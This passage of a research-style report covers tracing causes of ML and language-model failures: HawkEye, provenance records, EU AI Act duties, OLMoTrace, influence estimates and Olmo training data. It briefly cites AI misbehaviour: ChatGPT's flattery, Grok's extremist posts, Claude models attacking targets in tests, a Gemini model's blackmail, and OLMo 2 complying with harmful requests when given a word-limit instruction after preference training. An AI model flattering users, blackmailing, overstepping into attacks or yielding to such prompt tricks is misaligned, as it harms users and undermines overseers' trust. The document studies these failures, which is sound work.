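Meta has built a much larger system, HawkEye, for the models that rank and recommend content in its products. It guides the engineer on duty through a decision tree:

1. Find the models whose predictions got worse when the product's main metric did.
2. Compare the timing with the release of each snapshot, or saved version, of those models.
3. Find the features responsible for the change in predictions.
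4. Follow each suspect feature back through the data and code that produced it.
5. If the features look fine, compare the snapshot's weights with those of earlier, stable ones, and inspect the data it trained on.

In the third step, HawkEye first looks for features whose values changed along with the predictions, which is quick but shows only a correlation. It also removes features from the model's input to measure how much each one matters, and checks whether that importance has changed since earlier snapshots. Meta calls this ablation the stronger signal, but it takes longer.

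A decision tree suits failures that trace back to one main cause. If a bad snapshot does harm only in combination with a certain feature, an engineer who follows the branch for either one will find a real cause and may stop there. The links HawkEye keeps between features, snapshots and training data could help the engineer notice the other cause, but the published description doesn't include a test for combinations.

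### What teams keep in practice

Few companies have anything like HawkEye. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, the 2025 study that supplied the examples of pipeline faults at the start, reports on seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The teams usually kept versions of their code, stored configurations and tracked the structure of their tables, but nothing connected these records to their alerts. One participant said of configuration changes that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it".

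Only two of the seven groups had graphs of how data flowed through their pipelines. In both cases, the job-scheduling software produced the graph automatically. When the number of usable examples fell, one of these groups used its graph to quickly find the filter responsible. Another group, which had advanced monitoring but no graph, spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing false alarms to a changed setting where data entered the system.

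These are different faults at different companies, so the contrast is only suggestive. It's unclear how much a graph from one scheduling program would have helped the second group, whose models fed into decision rules that other teams managed. Participants from several groups said that faults often came from parts of the system that someone else owned, and automatic graphs tend to end at those same parts.

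The research literature has the same gap. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources. None covered all five layers of a system, and only eight covered four. There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on datasets or in controlled settings, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. Most of the 45 without a formal evaluation were websites of companies or projects offering monitoring tools.

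### Which records would have exposed known causes

The incidents in earlier sections allow a rough test of the claim that better records would make causes easier to find.

| Incident | Record that would have pointed to a cause | What it would not have shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Reward Report listing the new signal from user feedback | Whether the signal needed the other changes to do harm |
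| ChatGPT's goblins | Origin of each fine-tuning example, including which ones earlier models wrote | Why those models liked goblins |
| Claude's server bugs | Log of server changes, matched with complaints by time | The compiler bug that a workaround was hiding |
| Claude Code's decline | Full input to the model at each turn, with the old reasoning missing | Whether lower effort made this loss worse |
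| Grok's extremist posts | Full input to the model, including the old instructions | Which lines mattered, and how much depended on the model |
| Claude's attacks during tests | Network settings, stored next to the prompt that denied internet access | Why the models carried on when their targets looked real |

In every case, some record would have pointed to a real contributing factor, but only the first row relies on one of the six formats. The others need detailed records of what happened inside the pipeline. Grok's model card would have been the same before and after the harmful update, because nobody had changed the model. Grok's published system prompts would not have been enough either, because they describe what the model should receive, whereas a log records what it did receive.

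The table also relies on hindsight. It's easy to choose the right record once the cause is known, but an investigator at the time would have seen the important change among many harmless ones. Suppose a company made 40 changes in the week before a failure. With only a list of changes, the investigator would have to consider 40 single changes and 780 pairs. If a provenance graph shows that only six of the changes could have affected the bad answers, that leaves six single changes and 15 pairs. A team might be able to test all of those, but testing 780 pairs would usually be impractical.

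The last column shows two kinds of gap. Some causes, such as the compiler bug, would have been missing from any plausible record because nobody knew about them. In other cases, the record would have listed the right changes but not shown how they combined. More detail doesn't fix this second gap, because two changes made on the same day look the same in a log whether they interact, overlap or are unrelated. Finding out which requires a comparison or a rerun.

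Records can greatly reduce the work such comparisons take, though, as the reward scores of individual answers did in the goblin investigation. Reruns also depend on records, because nobody can put back an old script or table that the company has deleted.

### Whether documentation speeds up diagnosis

There appears to be no controlled study of this question. The available figures come mainly from companies describing their own tools. Meta reports that HawkEye brought "order of magnitude improvements" in the time engineers spend debugging, but doesn't give the number of incidents or the debugging times before and after. HawkEye also does much more than keep records, so even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much the records contributed. Naveed and colleagues mention a claim by Sentry, which sells monitoring software, that its product makes resolving incidents 20–30% faster, but they list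 it among the claims without a formal evaluation.

Testing whether linked records speed up diagnosis wouldn't be very difficult. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitoring tools by inserting faults into a pipeline, including combinations that span several layers, and measuring how long diagnosis takes. Researchers could give the same broken pipelines to two groups of engineers, one with linked records and the other with the usual scattered ones.

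Studies of whether better records help engineers find causes should measure accuracy as well as speed. A list of recent changes makes people more likely to blame the latest one, which can quickly lead them to the wrong answer or to half of the right one. In BugDoc's product-review pipeline, for example, such a list would have led engineers only to the new script. Engineers with better records might finish sooner but miss interactions more often.

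### Objections to recording everything

Padovani and colleagues acknowledge that provenance is unpopular for understandable reasons. Collecting it slows programs down, connecting it to existing software takes work, and developers may see no benefit until something breaks. Storage is also expensive. At a start-up where Shankar worked, the logs of one tracking tool needed a "purge" every few months. Faults can take years to appear, as some of the data cascades did, so the logs needed to trace them may already have been deleted.

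Shankar and Parameswaran suggest keeping a random sample of predictions and summaries of the rest. This works better for finding patterns than for explaining individual complaints. If a service handles a million requests and logs one in 1,000, a bug that affects 0.8% of requests will appear in the log about eight times. But if a user reports a strange answer, there is only a 0.1% chance that the log contains that request. A reasonable compromise would be to keep everything for a few weeks, and after that only a sample plus the requests that users complained about.

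Written documents have a different problem, which is that they go out of date. Generating them from code, as DAG Cards do, keeps the list of steps current but can't explain why a step exists. Even an accurate note of the reason may not help. Such a note for the workaround on Claude's servers would have supported the decision to remove it, since nobody knew the workaround was also hiding a compiler bug.

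That example also supports the most serious objection, that people record only what they expect to matter. The best response is to save raw inputs and outputs as well as chosen measurements, so that engineers can later ask questions nobody had anticipated. Shankar and Parameswaran make this the main aim of their design. But someone still has to decide what counts as an input, and may overlook something such as the random-number position missing from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's saved states.

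Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such omissions with a long checklist in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*. The checklist includes who labelled the data and when, the rules for excluding examples, the prompts used to generate any artificial data, and the software versions. They tested a small part of it by saving the data, cleaning steps and final formula for a simple model, a straight line fitted to one input variable. When they followed the saved steps in a spreadsheet, they got the same formula. This is a useful check that a record is complete, but it doesn't show that the checklist would be enough for a chatbot.

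*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, points out that a large language model's parameters don't link back to the documents that shaped them. Even a complete list of the training data would therefore show only which documents were included, not which ones influenced a particular answer. Tracing sources is harder still when a model learns from text that another model wrote, because the sources behind that text are also unknown. This is a good reason to label machine-written examples, as the goblin case suggests.

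The survey also notes that leading companies keep their training data secret for commercial reasons. A company can still use its own records or show them to an outside investigator in confidence, but nobody else can check the result. Secrecy also hampers companies that build products on someone else's model, because their provenance graph can't include that model's training data.

### What European law requires

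The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Before selling such a system, its provider must document the system's technical details, including the origin and cleaning of the training data, and must keep this documentation up to date. The system must also log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months would cover most of the incidents in the table, but not the slowest data cascades.

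Most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also simplifies smaller companies' documentation duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machinery will follow its own law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to that law, including those on logs and incident reports.

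*Article 73* of the AI Act normally requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident, such as serious damage to property, within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for certain other incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, which is sensible because finding the causes can take weeks, as it did with Claude's server bugs.

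After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective measures, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The article doesn't prescribe a method for finding root causes, but the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. An ablation on the live system could affect that evaluation, so a company that wants to experiment immediately should have a separate copy of the system.

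Article 73 will probably have little effect in practice before December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment's new dates concern a different chapter of the Act. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are among those postponed. To prepare for it, the European Commission has published a draft guide and a reporting template, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

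Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. Makers must document how they trained and tested each model, and makers of the most powerful models must also track and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary EU code of practice, these reports should also include a root cause analysis. The goblins would not have qualified as a serious incident under any of these rules. Regulators can get the full documentation on request, and companies that build on a model receive part of it, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

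## A language model whose training record is public

A few language models have public training records. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. Outsiders can therefore try to trace unwanted behaviour back through the training record, which only employees can do for ChatGPT or Claude. Olmo models are much smaller and less capable than the leading chatbots, but their training goes through similar stages.

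### What Ai2 releases and what is missing

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released them with their checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

| Stage | What Ai2 published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The mix of about 6 trillion tokens used in training, and the pool of 9 trillion it came from |
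| Mid-training, on selected text such as mathematics and code | The mix of 100 billion tokens, and its pool |
| Training on long documents | The mix of 50 or 100 billion tokens, and its pool |
| Post-training | Example answers, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement-learning tasks |
| All training stages | Code, logs and intermediate checkpoints |
| Evaluation | Code for the tests, and for removing test questions from the training data |
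| Use | A public demo, but no logs of users' conversations or of the servers |

The last row shows the largest gap. A server bug, or a stray instruction like those that triggered Grok's misbehaviour, would not appear in this record.

The record also stops wherever another company's model wrote the training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the fine-tuning examples for the chat version of Olmo 3 draw on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

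The checkpoints don't always form a simple sequence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) notes that the 7B and 13B versions of the earlier OLMo 2 each merge several mid-training runs, so an investigator has to pick one run to represent that stage.

Ai2 has since released more models. A December 2025 update to its *Olmo 3* announcement added Olmo 3.1, whose reasoning model had three more weeks of reinforcement learning. In March 2026, Ai2 announced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7B model with a different architecture. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their data, code, test results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. A larger successor was apparently still to come in October, when *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) described new training software as part of "the next generation of Olmo".

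### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

OLMoTrace is a tool that highlights the parts of an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
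2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten training passages that contain each one.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the user's question and the whole answer.

The first step is the hardest because OLMo 2's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 prepares an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The tool can then search the index by repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes only about 40 steps. For each position in the answer, the tool looks up the rest of the answer from there onwards. If that text isn't in the index, the longest match for its beginning must be next to where it would have been, so one search per position finds all the matches. These searches can run in parallel.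 In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the passages took 4.46 seconds on average, for answers averaging 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace decides which stretches are distinctive by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens in the training data. A lower product means a more distinctive stretch. Five tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data give 10⁻¹⁵, while seven that each make up a twentieth give about 10⁻⁹, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours those sharing many of the query's rarer words. GPT-4o rated the top document relevant 63% of the time.

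### Why a match doesn't show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. In one example, the model's answer includes the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. The match is good evidence that the model was exposed to the sentence, but many other documents contain the same fact, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the matched document. In another example, a step in a mathematical solution appears in the post-training data, but the match doesn't show whether the model memorized the step or derived it.

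A search for matching text can also miss the cause of an output. A model can learn a fact from a paraphrase, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces of code with renamed variables. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins likely came from a reward signal, but a search of the pretraining data would mostly find fairy tales and games.

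### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Influence estimates address the causal question directly: how would the model's output change if one example had been missing from its training? The exact answer requires retraining the model without that example, and doing this for billions of documents is impossible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual approximation for a training example z and an answer q:

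influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on a text changes with each of the model's parameters, and the Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on q would rise if z were removed.

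Suppose a simple model predicts the clinic's missed appointments by averaging four past weeks, which had 48, 50, 52 and 70. It predicts 55, and the next week has 60. The loss, defined as half the squared error, is 12.5. Without the week of 70, the prediction would be 50 and the loss would also be 50, a rise of 37.5. The formula uses gradients of 55 − 60 = −5 and 55 − 70 = −15, and H is 1, so it estimates a rise of (−5 × −15) ÷ 4 = 18.75. This estimate has the right sign but is only half the actual rise, because the formula is accurate only when removing an example hardly changes the model. With thousands of past weeks, the estimated and actual rises would nearly agree.

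For a language model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method replaces it with a simpler approximation. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, which is rarely true of a language model.

Even a perfect estimate of each example's influence would miss overlaps between examples, as the counterfactual test did with the clinic's evening patients. If a hundred documents give the date of the Space Needle, each has an influence close to zero, because the model could still learn the date from the others.

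### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates on facts and on grammatical patterns, such as the one that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing the pattern, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence estimates picked out the same sentences. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern. The largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's.

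Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a more exact method that follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Their small models learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and exercises. The researchers removed random groups of examples, retrained, and compared the changes in loss that the method predicted with the actual ones. They used a score where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means chance. The method scored only about 0.2 over a whole training run, but 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step stretches.

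The scores for individual blocks of text also barely correlated with those from another run with a different random seed (0.09 at most). Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over. For example, worked solutions were consistently among the data that affected the model most. With all of them deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

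*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) examined which kinds of training data mattered for Olmo 3 7B's skills, because the scores of single documents were too noisy. The study sorted documents into 576 groups by topic and format, and found that social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on different groups. As a partial check, it made the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning. This harmed the corresponding skill more than unlearning random documents did.

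Checking estimates by retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to do this. There is little evidence that the scores of individual documents are accurate for a full pretraining run as large as Olmo 3's.

### A harmful habit that appeared in preference training

It takes less work to start by giving every checkpoint the same test and seeing where the results change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 and 48 after the two later stages. These results identify the stage where most of the improvement happened, but not what in that stage caused it, because both the data and the training method had changed.

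Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) went further with an unwanted behaviour. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable than the rejected one. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, of the interpretability company Goodfire, noticed that after DPO the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request came with an instruction about format. For a request to spread false information about a competitor, the share of harmful answers was:

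| | Request alone | Request with "no more than 50 words" |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0% | 0% |
| After DPO | 0% | 95% |

This is an interaction between the training and the prompt, and all four combinations were measured. A similar jump appeared across 120 prompts from real conversations, each tried 100 times.

To find the responsible data, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's activations for its new harmful answers with those for its old refusals. They then looked for training pairs where the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in a similar way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

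Finally, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair that included an answer from any of four of these models reduced harmful answers by 84%. If all 20 models wrote equally many answers, this last change removed over a third of the data, so it isn't good evidence that those four were especially to blame.

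The pairs therefore contributed to the behaviour, but they were themselves based on grades from GPT-4o. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred answer. The public data shows which answers GPT-4o graded highest, but not why it graded compliance above refusal.

Goodfire later found a similar loss of refusals in Olmo 3 and traced part of it to individual preference pairs. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said they "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed", because they could change a component and compare the result with the official checkpoints (Ai2, 2026).

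### When removing the obvious data doesn't help

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on seven habits that were more common in Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning. These included using bold type, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. To save money, they fine-tuned a simplified version of the model on about 25,000 examples. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing 10% at random, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests.

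The methods had some success in a test where half the examples gave risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes a model misbehave more widely. Removing the half of the examples that a language model rated most harmful reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Using influence estimates to choose which examples to remove reduced them only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for random removal.

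The failure on ordinary habits is surprising because some of the suspected causes were so obvious. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid". Removing all bold formatting from the training data didn't make the model use bold less often. Most of the habits appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems.

Rosser and Lee suspect, but have not proven, that the model had already learned many of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant talks, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Before fine-tuning, the model often failed to act as an assistant, which would have hidden these habits. If they are right, comparing checkpoints shows when a habit appears but not when the model learned it. Mid-training can't be the only source, because most of the habits also appeared when the researchers skipped it and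 fine-tuned for longer.

A habit can also come from the "teacher", the model that wrote the training answers. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares Olmo with a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. It attributes the Gemini model's confusion about dates, and its blackmail in Anthropic's test, largely to unexpected transfer from the teacher. Filtering out answers that show the habit may have little effect, because the remaining answers come from the same teacher.

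### Whether the public record was enough

Researchers could use the record alone to find when the harmful compliance appeared and to list suspect pairs, but not to establish that those pairs contributed to it. Rosser and Lee also had plausible suspects, and learned only by retraining that removing them made little difference. But outsiders could run these experiments only because Ai2 had published the starting checkpoints, the data and the code.

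Late training stages are much more practical to rerun than early ones. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips and cost about $2.75 million. Pretraining and the other early stages took 47 of those days. An outsider who suspects the preference data can start from the checkpoint just before DPO, but one who suspects the pretraining data may have to retrain from scratch.

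Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips, so an academic laboratory could pretrain it with and without a suspect kind of text. However, the Olmicro models are base models, so anyone studying a chatbot's behaviour would also have to post-train them. And a model with 275 million parameters may be too weak to show the behaviour.
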